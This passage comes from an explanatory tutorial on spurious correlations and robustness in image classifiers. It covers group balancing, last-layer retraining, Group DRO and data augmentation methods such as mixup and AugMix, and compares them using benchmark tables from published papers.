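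*Subsampling* discards examples until all groups are the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, this keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 in total. Each training pass is about 21 times faster, but more than 98% of the images of landbirds on land are discarded, which may include every image of some species. Training several models on different subsets and averaging their predictions recovers some of the lost information.

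*Oversampling* keeps every example and repeats the rare ones. To match the largest group, each waterbird on land would have to appear about 62 times per pass. Oversampling gives the same expected loss as weighting and has the same main drawback, which is that a large network can memorise the 56 images however often they are repeated.

SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, creates new rare examples instead of copying old ones:

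1. Pick a rare example, x₁.
2. Find its nearest neighbours within the same class and choose one at random, x₂.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add the point x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁) to the training set, with the same label.

If SMOTE interpolates between a patient aged 60 with a temperature of 38.0°C and one aged 70 with 39.0°C, a λ of 0.3 gives a synthetic patient aged 63 with 38.3°C. Such values are plausible in tables of measurements, but blending the pixels of two photographs produces something like a double exposure. Generative models can make more realistic images. SMOTE balances classes, but the groups within them can remain unbalanced. Only 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are shown on land, so most of the interpolated waterbirds would be on water. Developers would have to apply SMOTE within each group to balance the groups.

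*Balanced batches* draw the same number of examples from each group at every training step. With ordinary batches of 32 images, 69% of batches contain no waterbird on land. When one appears, its weight of 21.4 gives it about half the total weight of the batch, so a single photograph strongly affects that update. A balanced batch has eight images from each group, which gives the same average effect as weighting with much steadier updates.

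In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling or reweighting the data matched more elaborate methods on the usual benchmarks, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between models than for training them. Developers with a small budget for labelling groups should therefore probably start with the validation set.

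### Why weights lose their effect in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues showed that an overparameterised linear model converges to the same classifier with or without weights. Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019) had already reported something similar in deep networks. Weights changed what the networks learned early in training, but this effect shrank as training continued.

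The reason is fairly easy to see from the usual loss for two classes. Let m be an example's *margin*, the amount by which the score for the correct label exceeds the score for the wrong one. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) once m is large. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 21.4 therefore acts like subtracting 3.1 from the margin, and a weight of 0.34 acts like adding 1.1. This difference of about 4 matters a lot early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2. But a network that can fit every example keeps lowering its loss by pushing all the margins up, and the difference hardly matters by the time they reach 50.

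Anything that keeps the margins small should preserve the effect of importance weighting, and early stopping does this directly. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network weights restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network), but dropout did not. They were uneasy about using the penalty because the influence of the rare examples then depends on its strength as well as on the importance weights. In practice, developers have to tune the penalty on validation data with group labels.

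Subsampling has less of this problem because it removes majority examples. The 224 balanced images contain no correlation between bird and background for a network to learn, however long it trains. Sagawa and colleagues also found that subsampling the majority worked in overparameterised models where reweighting failed.

### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling leaves too little data to train a large network from the beginning, but it may leave enough to correct one. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from the idea that a network trained with ERM has learned to detect both the bird and the background, and that its final layer simply relies too heavily on the background. Developers can therefore:

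1. train the whole network on all the data with ERM;
2. take a separate set of examples with group labels and subsample it until the groups are equal;
3. freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

The last layer has relatively few parameters, so step 3 needs little data and takes minutes. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the balanced set in the original experiments was a quarter the size of the training set, and the results were similar to those of the best methods available.

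The balanced set should be separate from the training data because a network may have memorised its training images. The loss on those images is then close to zero, so retraining on them changes almost nothing. DFR also can't help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the intended feature, as in the experiments where simplicity bias left the complex features unused.

### Inferring the groups from a trained model

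Developers who lack group labels can look for examples that a biased model gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model briefly with ERM, so that it learns little beyond the easy pattern. It then gives more weight to the training examples this model misclassifies and trains a second model on the reweighted data. On Waterbirds, the first model should misclassify many of the waterbirds on land.

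The first model will also misclassify other images, including mislabelled ones. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, there would be about 48 mislabelled images, nearly as many as there are waterbirds on land, and the second model would learn from them with extra emphasis. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li and colleagues make the same objection to methods that use errors, losses or gradients, because label noise and ordinary difficulty produce the same signals.

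In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead check whether each example lies closer, in the network's feature space, to another class's average than to its own. A waterbird on land, for example, should lie closer to the landbird average. This check splits each class into two subsets, which they weight equally to compute a balanced class average. They then learn a simple rescaling of the features that pulls every example towards its class's balanced average, and retrain the classifier. Across four standard benchmarks and a medical data set, they report worst-group accuracy on average 20 percentage points higher than with ERM.

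The method works only if the spurious feature is strong enough. In their simplified model, the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength B, and the two agree in a share ρ of examples. An example in which they disagree lies closer to the wrong class when

(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

B only has to exceed 1.05 if they agree 95% of the time, but it must exceed 1.41 if they agree 75% of the time. Below that threshold, the method finds no minority examples, so it could miss a moderately strong shortcut. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* addresses this by looking for the split in several networks' feature spaces, since a bias that is blurred in one may be clearer in another. It keeps only the examples that return to their own class when the split is removed from the target model's features.

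The *debiasing variational autoencoder* (DB-VAE), from Amini and colleagues in 2019, looks for rarity instead of errors. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which may come to represent properties such as skin tone or pose, and learns to rebuild the image from them. During training, DB-VAE counts how common each value is and samples each image with a probability proportional to

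1/(q₁ + α) · 1/(q₂ + α) · …

where q₁ is the frequency of the image's first value, and α controls the strength of the correction. Consider two images that differ in one value, which has a frequency of 1% for the first image and 20% for the second. With α = 0.01, the method draws the first about 10 times as often. With α = 0.1, the ratio is under 3.

Amini and colleagues used this method in face detection to sample faces more evenly. If developers applied it to all of Waterbirds at once, it could miss the waterbirds on land, because 74% of the images have a land background and only the combination with a waterbird is rare. They would need to apply it to each class separately. The method would also sample corrupted images more often, since those are rare too.

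### Pruning the data and choosing a coreset

Developers can also remove the examples that teach the shortcut. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (ICLR 2025), Mulchandani and Kim traced a model's reliance on a spurious feature to a small number of the examples that contain it. In these images, the spurious feature is simple and the intended one is hard to make out, such as a half-hidden waterbird on open water. Pruning them removes much of what teaches the model to rely on the background.

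A *coreset* is a small subset used in place of the whole training set. Most selection methods score each example by its difficulty, such as its loss during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) shows why this goes wrong when the data contains a spurious feature. If the feature is strong enough, a simplified network learns it first. For a period early in training, the expected loss is then below ln 2 (the loss from guessing between two classes) for every majority example, where the feature matches the label, and above ln 2 for every minority example, where it doesn't. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the feature matches the label. If the spurious feature is the background, even an odd-looking landbird counts as easy when it is pictured on land.

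Their own method, TCSL-CS, tries to score the bird and the background separately without group labels:

1. Train a first model that gives more weight to whatever it already finds easy, so that it learns the background.
2. Freeze it and train a second model, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's scores.
3. Record each image's average loss under both models.
4. Fill the coreset first with images that the background model found hard, then with images it found easy, using the second model's losses to choose among these.

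The second step pushes the second model to rely on the bird. For a waterbird on land, the first model might give "waterbird" a probability of 2%. The second model must then favour "waterbird" by ln(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.9, in log-odds to bring the combined probability up to 50%. For a waterbird on water, the first model is already right, so the second has little left to learn.

Fazla and Hashemi compared subsets containing 10% of the training data. The figures below are worst-group accuracies, with average accuracies in brackets. cMNIST contains coloured digits, while MetaShift and UrbanCars-B contain photographs with misleading surroundings. The difficulty score is EL2N, which measures the size of a model's error.

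| Subset | Uses group labels | Waterbirds | cMNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 62.2% (96.7%) | 1.8% (24.8%) | 66.0% (81.8%) | 51.1% (76.1%) |
| Easiest | No | 39.9% (93.9%) | 0.0% (15.9%) | 53.5% (78.8%) | 35.6% (68.1%) |
| Hardest | No | 88.1% (89.5%) | 52.7% (76.6%) | 35.2% (59.6%) | 28.5% (56.6%) |
| Random, balanced by group | Yes | 92.7% (93.7%) | 71.7% (87.6%) | 70.1% (81.1%) | 84.0% (86.6%) |
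| TCSL-CS | No | 91.9% (92.8%) | 83.4% (91.8%) | 79.4% (85.0%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

Choosing the hardest examples worked on Waterbirds but did worse than a random subset on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, so a good result on Waterbirds alone is weak evidence for a selection method. The simple balanced subset did about as well as TCSL-CS on two of the four data sets. Its result on cMNIST varied by about 14 points across three seeds, so the gap between it and TCSL-CS there is uncertain. Random balancing is much less work for developers who have group labels.

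### Comparisons on standard benchmarks

The usual yardstick for these methods is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), which changes the training objective instead of the data. It minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over f of max over g of E[ L(f(x), y) | g ]

In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. This requires a group label for every training example. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for this method beside those for plain resampling, with most of the figures taken from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Average accuracy is again in brackets. ColorMNIST is another set of coloured digits.

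| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% (84.1%) | 62.6% (95.1%) | 82.6% (91.3%) | 30.9% (38.2%) |
| Resampling | 77.7% (89.4%) | 87.4% (92.0%) | 85.6% (91.2%) | 72.2% (73.7%) |
| Group DRO | 78.6% (88.8%) | 89.0% (91.4%) | 85.6% (91.0%) | 73.1% (73.5%) |

Group DRO never outperforms resampling by more than 1.6 points, which fits Idrissi's conclusion that simple balancing is hard to beat. Resampling also needs group labels to balance groups rather than classes.

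Fazla and Hashemi report which methods use group labels, though they copied many of the figures from earlier papers:

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in tuning | Waterbirds | cMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced by class | No | No | 81.2% (98.0%) | 56.6% (76.0%) |
| ERM, balanced by group | Yes | Yes | 90.0% (98.2%) | 81.5% (91.8%) |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% (93.5%) | 58.7% (76.6%) |
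| DFR | No | Yes | 92.1% (96.7%) | 74.2% (93.7%) |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | 86.0% (93.6%) | 74.0% (not given) |
| TCSL-CS | No | No | 91.9% (92.8%) | 83.4% (91.8%) |

The "No" for DFR understates its need for group labels, because it retrains the last layer on examples that have them. Just Train Twice infers groups during training but still needs group labels for tuning, so developers without any shouldn't expect these scores from it.

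The Waterbirds baselines also differ between the two papers, with worst-group accuracy of 69.1% in one table and 81.2% in the other. Each paper proposes a new method, which does well in that paper's comparison.

### A test with scarce data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests conditions closer to those of a small hospital. Delzer and Bender used five image data sets. They used four of these in a "symmetric" version, where both classes had a rare group, and an "asymmetric" version, where only one did. Each version had just 800 training and 200 validation images, and each rare group made up 1% of the data, or eight training images. The fifth data set, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to judge each follicle's stage of growth, and its size is a natural shortcut.

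All the methods started from the same biased networks. DFR and Group DRO received the true group labels for both training and tuning. The last column shows results for *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), which needs no group labels. CFKD generates altered images that fool the biased model, has a teacher label them, and adds the informative ones to the training set. The figures are worst-group accuracies, with the mean over the four groups in brackets.

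| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% (51.1%) | 4.8% (52.1%) | 50.3% (61.3%) | 88.3% (94.5%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% (68.1%) | 50.0% (73.9%) | 58.8% (77.1%) | 78.0% (91.5%) |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3% (51.3%) | 34.1% (57.5%) | 4.8% (56.3%) | 51.2% (79.6%) |
| CelebA smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% (59.4%) | 1.5% (58.2%) | 42.7% (64.0%) | 84.4% (86.6%) |
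| CelebA blond, symmetric | 38.2% (72.7%) | 35.8% (73.1%) | 39.4% (73.0%) | 52.1% (79.1%) |
| CelebA blond, asymmetric | 40.6% (76.2%) | 41.8% (76.9%) | 43.0% (77.2%) | 67.9% (87.2%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% (55.3%) | 23.0% (63.2%) | 53.9% (72.6%) | 45.9% (78.7%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% (75.4%) | 60.5% (81.8%) | 75.6% (81.0%) | 36.2% (75.4%) |
| Follicles | 48.1% (72.5%) | 70.8% (82.7%) | 66.7% (79.2%) | 66.7% (83.9%) |

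Averaged over the nine rows, worst-group accuracy was 22% before correction, 36% with DFR, 48% with Group DRO and 63% with CFKD. DFR and Group DRO do much worse here than they do on the standard benchmarks.

Delzer and Bender drew DFR's balanced set from the training images so that every method used the same data. In most cases, this left DFR with only 32 images, eight per group, all of which the network already classified correctly. On Follicles, the balanced set had 93 images per group, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand, and DFR achieved the best worst-group score of any method in the study. The data sets differ in other ways, so this comparison is informal, but it suggests that going from eight examples per group to about a hundred may matter more than the choice of method. The design may also have hurt group DRO, which normally trains a network from the start.

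The result for CFKD needs more caution. In these experiments, its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender had also co-written earlier work on CFKD. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD reduced performance on the worst group, and they could not explain why. Still, its advantage on most of the data sets is large, and it makes sense that creating more minority examples would help when there are only eight.

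Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests with group labels inferred by SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. On four of the nine data sets, the inferred labels were too poor to use. On one of the others, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. Correcting with wrong group labels can be worse than not correcting at all. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6% with inferred labels, below that of the uncorrected model.

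The tiny validation sets hurt two other methods in the study most. Both suppress the spurious feature inside the network and have many settings to tune. Group DRO has fewer settings and was more consistent. With this little validation data, a method with very few settings is the safer choice, even if a more flexible one could perform better when well tuned.

### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing doesn't change the labels, so it can't undo discrimination recorded in them. If lenders wrongly rejected half of the creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood, doubling the weight of that neighbourhood doubles the influence of both the correct and the incorrect decisions. Addressing this requires new labels or a different target, such as actual repayment. But repayment data exist only for people who received loans, which introduces selection bias.

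Rare groups are also easy to memorise. In the reproducibility study, most of the uncorrected networks classified every rare training image correctly, yet several scored below 10% on new images from the same groups. A method that relies on the training loss would not detect this problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* extends Group DRO to address it by training against the worst plausible shift within each group as well as between groups. The shift allowed within a group is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group. For Waterbirds, it would be about eight times as large for the 56 rare images as for the 3,498 common ones.

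In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li and colleagues cite evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a model's reliance on another. They add that the attribute people chose to label may not be the one the model uses. For example, balancing X-rays by scanner does not stop a model from relying on metal markers in the images.

Small balanced sets can even create shortcuts. An irrelevant feature that appears in half of all images will appear in at least seven images in a group of eight about 3.5% of the time, so three or four out of 100 such features will look typical of the group by chance. The reproducibility study found an example in Camelyon17, where a black bar across some images occurred by chance in only one class. Developers should therefore repeat the whole audit after debiasing, including the checks on attributes that looked harmless the first time.

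Debiasing also often lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points and lowered average accuracy by almost 4. Whether this is worthwhile depends on who will use the model. Suppose one version of the X-ray classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases in bedridden patients and 95% in everyone else, while a debiased version detects 90% and 92%. The debiased version finds more cases in total only if bedridden patients make up more than 23% of those with pneumonia. At a hospital where they make up 10%, for every 1,000 patients with pneumonia, it would miss 10 fewer bedridden patients but 27 more of the others, or 17 more in total. If bedridden patients are also the most likely to die of a missed diagnosis, the hospital may still reasonably prefer the debiased version.

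## How to augment the training data

The X-ray developers have no images from scanner D to weight, but they can make their existing X-rays look more like the ones it might produce, for example by adding noise or lowering the contrast. This is *augmentation*, which means adding altered or synthetic training examples whose labels follow from the originals.

### What a transformation assumes about the label

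With augmentation, developers minimise the average loss on randomly altered copies of the n training examples instead of on the originals:

R̂_aug(f) = (1/n) · [ E L(f(t(x₁)), y₁) + … + E L(f(t(xₙ)), yₙ) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation by a few degrees, and E is the average over its possible values. The transformed input keeps its original label, so using t assumes that the label does not depend on what t changes.

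A mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so its label stays correct. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the right side of the body, which is a rare condition. If the model has to detect that condition, the mirrored copy of a normal X-ray has the wrong label. If it only has to detect pneumonia, which can affect either lung, the label is still correct, although real X-rays rarely show that anatomy. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the image. It can also depend on the strength of the change. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 10 degrees, but after 180 degrees it is a 9.

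*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that if a transformation changes the true answer but the altered examples keep their original labels, a model with enough capacity to fit them all must learn something other than the true rule. Adding more images won't correct this, because each one brings more wrongly labelled copies.

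### Methods that alter images

The most common transformations are geometric changes (flips, rotations, shifts and crops) and colour changes (brightness, contrast and hue). The standard crop for ImageNet models cuts out a rectangle of random size, shape and position, then resizes it to the network's input size. The rectangle usually covers between 8% and 100% of the image's area and has a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. For an image of 400 by 400 pixels, the smallest square crop is therefore about 113 by 113 pixels.

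*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) introduced *Cutout*, which masks one contiguous block of the image so that the network has to use the rest. Cutout can also imitate real obstructions. For example, Ben Braiek and Khomh note that replacing part of a traffic sign with white pixels may mimic snow.

All of these need somebody to decide which changes are harmless, and the answer differs between data sets. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, wanted a method that needs no such knowledge. Mixup blends two random training examples and blends their labels in the same proportion:

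x̃ = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

ỹ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

Suppose mixup blends a cat image with a dog image, and λ, the weight on the cat image, is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 170, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. The loss on this image is lowest when the network predicts those probabilities. Each λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while a small α makes most blends almost identical to one of the originals. SMOTE uses the same interpolation, but only within a class. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing only images with the same label did not produce mixup's gains.

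Mixup assumes that labels change linearly between examples, which can be wrong. If the data have one feature, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1, an equal blend of the two A examples lands exactly on B but is labelled A. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) gives a data set on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but proves that mixup does minimise it under fairly mild conditions.

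*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simpler case in which ERM and mixup disagree slightly. A quarter of the examples at x = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at x = 1. A logistic model trained with ERM matches these frequencies exactly, with a slope of ln 3, or about 1.10. Mixup adds blended points whose average labels lie on a straight line, but the logistic curve bends away from that line, so the best-fitting slope is lower. If the two inputs are equally common, the slope is about 1.09, and the prediction at x = 1 falls from 75% to 74.8%.

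*CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of a dog photograph covers a quarter of a cat photograph, the label is 75% cat and 25% dog, even if the piece shows only grass.

*Style transfer* redraws a photograph with the textures of another picture, such as a painting, while keeping the shapes. The label stays the same, on the assumption that it doesn't depend on texture. This assumption seems reasonable for cars but much less so for tissue slides, where a pathologist may need the texture to recognise a tumour.

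Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine many simple changes without letting the image drift too far from the original:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colours.
2. Apply each chain to the original image separately.
3. Blend the three results with random weights that sum to 1.
4. Blend that mixture with the original, using another random weight.
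5. Repeat the process to get a second altered image.

If the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original gets a weight of 0.4, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

AugMix also changes the training objective. The usual loss applies only to the original image, and a *consistency loss* penalises the network if its predictions for the three versions differ. It takes the average M of the three sets of predicted probabilities and measures how far each set is from it:

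JS = (1/3) · [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and one altered copy but 0.6 on the other copy, JS is about 0.06. If all three predictions agree, JS is zero, whether or not they are correct.

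(Adversarial training is augmentation with the worst-case change to each image, and in the AugMix experiments it raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 17.3%.)

### Results on clean and corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with each method, plus ordinary flips and crops. They tested the networks on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. The figures are average error rates. AutoAugment is a set of augmentation rules that a search procedure tuned for clean accuracy.

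| Added method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

Every method slightly reduced the error on clean images, but cutout and CutMix made the networks a little worse on corrupted images. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor way to choose an augmentation for robustness.

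Most of AugMix's advantage seems to come from the variety of its augmentations. With standard training, one network had an error of 26.9% on corrupted images. Random chains of operations alone reduced it to 17.0%, blending several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Adding more mixing, by applying AugMix on top of mixup, raised the error to 13.3%.

Mixup has other effects that these averages don't show. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the final test error was 44.6% with ERM and 12.7% with strong mixup, because blended labels are harder to memorise. But a small speech network did slightly worse with mixup, its error rising from 10.3% to 11.3% at the stronger setting. Mixup also made probabilities less trustworthy on clean images. In the AugMix experiments, it widened the average gap between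 a network's confidence and its accuracy from 5.7 to 13.9 points on these images, but narrowed it from 23.0 to 11.4 points on corrupted ones.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Style transfer lowered the corruption error to 73.3 but raised the clean error to 27.2%. Using both gave a corruption error of 64.9 and a clean error of 25.2%. These were record results in 2019. Augmentation has remained a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

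### When the augmentation resembles the test

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with an ImageNet-C corruption, including contrast, brightness and all forms of blur and noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution isn't enough. They trained networks on several augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested the networks on motion-blurred images. Geometric augmentations helped a lot and colour augmentations didn't help at all. With geometric augmentations, the training procedure overlaid shifted copies of each image, which made it look blurred.

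To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues passed images through a trained network and recorded how much each transformation changed the features in its last hidden layer, on average. They then computed the distance from a corruption to the nearest augmentation:

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖

where f(a) is the average change that augmentation a causes and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. They used the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

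They then tried all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so networks did better when the augmentation was more like the test corruption. Brightness was an exception.

For a stricter test, called ImageNet-C̄, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C while matching its overall difficulty for a network with default augmentation. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50, then each method's improvement over the baseline in points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image, and DeepAugment distorts the image's representation inside a network.

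| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

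Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about 13%. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new set, so it isn't simply harder than ImageNet-C.

Even the gains on ImageNet-C̄ depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, the errors for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 57.4%, while AugMix's would be lower, at 54.3%. So broad augmentation seems to give some general robustness, but much less than results on the original benchmark suggested.

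Resemblance is a problem only when developers claim robustness to changes they haven't anticipated. If they claim robustness to scanner D, an augmentation that closely imitates it is what they want.

The evidence is even weaker for natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found at most a weak link between synthetic and natural robustness, though Mintun and colleagues point out that another study reached a conflicting conclusion. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because improvements may carry over only to real changes that look like the synthetic ones, but they did not test this on real photographs.

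### How to hold out a family of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. ImageNet-C then amounts to a test set of 15 items, and many of them are near-duplicates of the training items. The natural remedy is to withhold a whole family of changes:

1. Sort all the available changes into families by how the result looks, such as noise, blur, colour, warping and obstruction. Names can mislead. Overlaid shifted copies belong with blur, and "glass blur", which swaps nearby pixels, behaved more like noise in Mintun's results.
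2. Choose one family and remove every augmentation that resembles it. A distance like the one above can catch resemblances that people miss.
3. Train with the remaining augmentations, test on the withheld family, and compare the result with a network that had only default augmentation.
4. Repeat for each of the other families.
5. If the developers tune the strength of the augmentations, use one family for tuning and keep another, dissimilar one for the final test.

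Hendrycks and Dietterich supply extra corruptions for validation, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 to use in the last step.

Withholding each of five families of changes in turn takes at least five training runs per method, plus the baseline. The released model can still train on all five families. The results on the withheld families estimate how well the method works on a change that nobody listed.

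### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on particular classes. When Balestriero and colleagues added random crops to the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, averaged over 20 runs. The damage can also carry over to new tasks. They froze the trained networks and fitted a new final layer on iNaturalist, a dataset covering 10,000 species. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

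Dramatic examples are easy to find among 1,000 classes, so the overall count matters more. Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping helps, class by class. At 99% confidence, they rejected it for 26 classes (2.6%) with ResNet-50, where chance alone should produce no more than about 10. With two newer architectures, the figures were 0.7% and 0.0%, no more than expected by chance. Augmentation also isn't the only technique that can harm individual classes. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and has nothing to do with images, gave 15.3% for ResNet-50.

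Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that faulty labels explain much of the accuracy loss. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when it shows several objects or two labels mean the same thing ("sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes). They rescored the models with a newer set of labels that accepts any correct answer. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. With these labels, the strongest crops gave the best accuracy for barn spiders. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a loss of 4 points is two photographs, and some of the remaining losses may be noise.

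The rest comes from classes that cropping makes look more alike. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still carry the training label "car", so the network learns to label photographs of wheels as "car". In the worst-affected classes, about 53% of confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, 16% labels that mean nearly the same thing, and 10% unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

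This explains why it didn't work when Balestriero and colleagues removed the augmentation from the classes that had lost accuracy. In the wheel example, that would leave the car crops unchanged, so the network would still learn to call close-ups of wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced the cropping for classes like "car", which the network had started to predict too often. For each of these classes, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest total mistakes, counting both objects in the class that the network missed and other objects it wrongly put there.

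| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong, but none for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but reduced for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovers almost half of the difference between strong and mild cropping on the affected classes and lowers the average by only 0.1 points, but it requires first training models at several cropping strengths.

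Other augmentations have similar effects. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the analysis to methods that mix images, such as mixup. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a way to reduce the harm, which it measures by the gap between the most and least accurate classes. This measure needs care because a method can also narrow the gap by making the best class worse.

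Crops can strengthen shortcuts in the same way. If a crop of a waterbird photograph contains only water but keeps the label "waterbird", the network learns to classify by background. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard augmentation increased reliance on spurious features. Colour changes are not always safe either. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an augmentation alters its colours.

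### Counterfactual edits

The transformations so far apply the same kinds of change to every example. A *counterfactual edit* changes one chosen detail of a single example and updates the label if the change affects it. For text, an editor might turn "The plot is dull, and it rained on our way home" into "The plot is gripping, and it rained on our way home", and change the label from negative to positive. Both versions go into the training set. The rain now appears once with each label, so this pair doesn't train the model to associate it with either. Editors can also change something irrelevant, such as the name of an actor, and keep the label.

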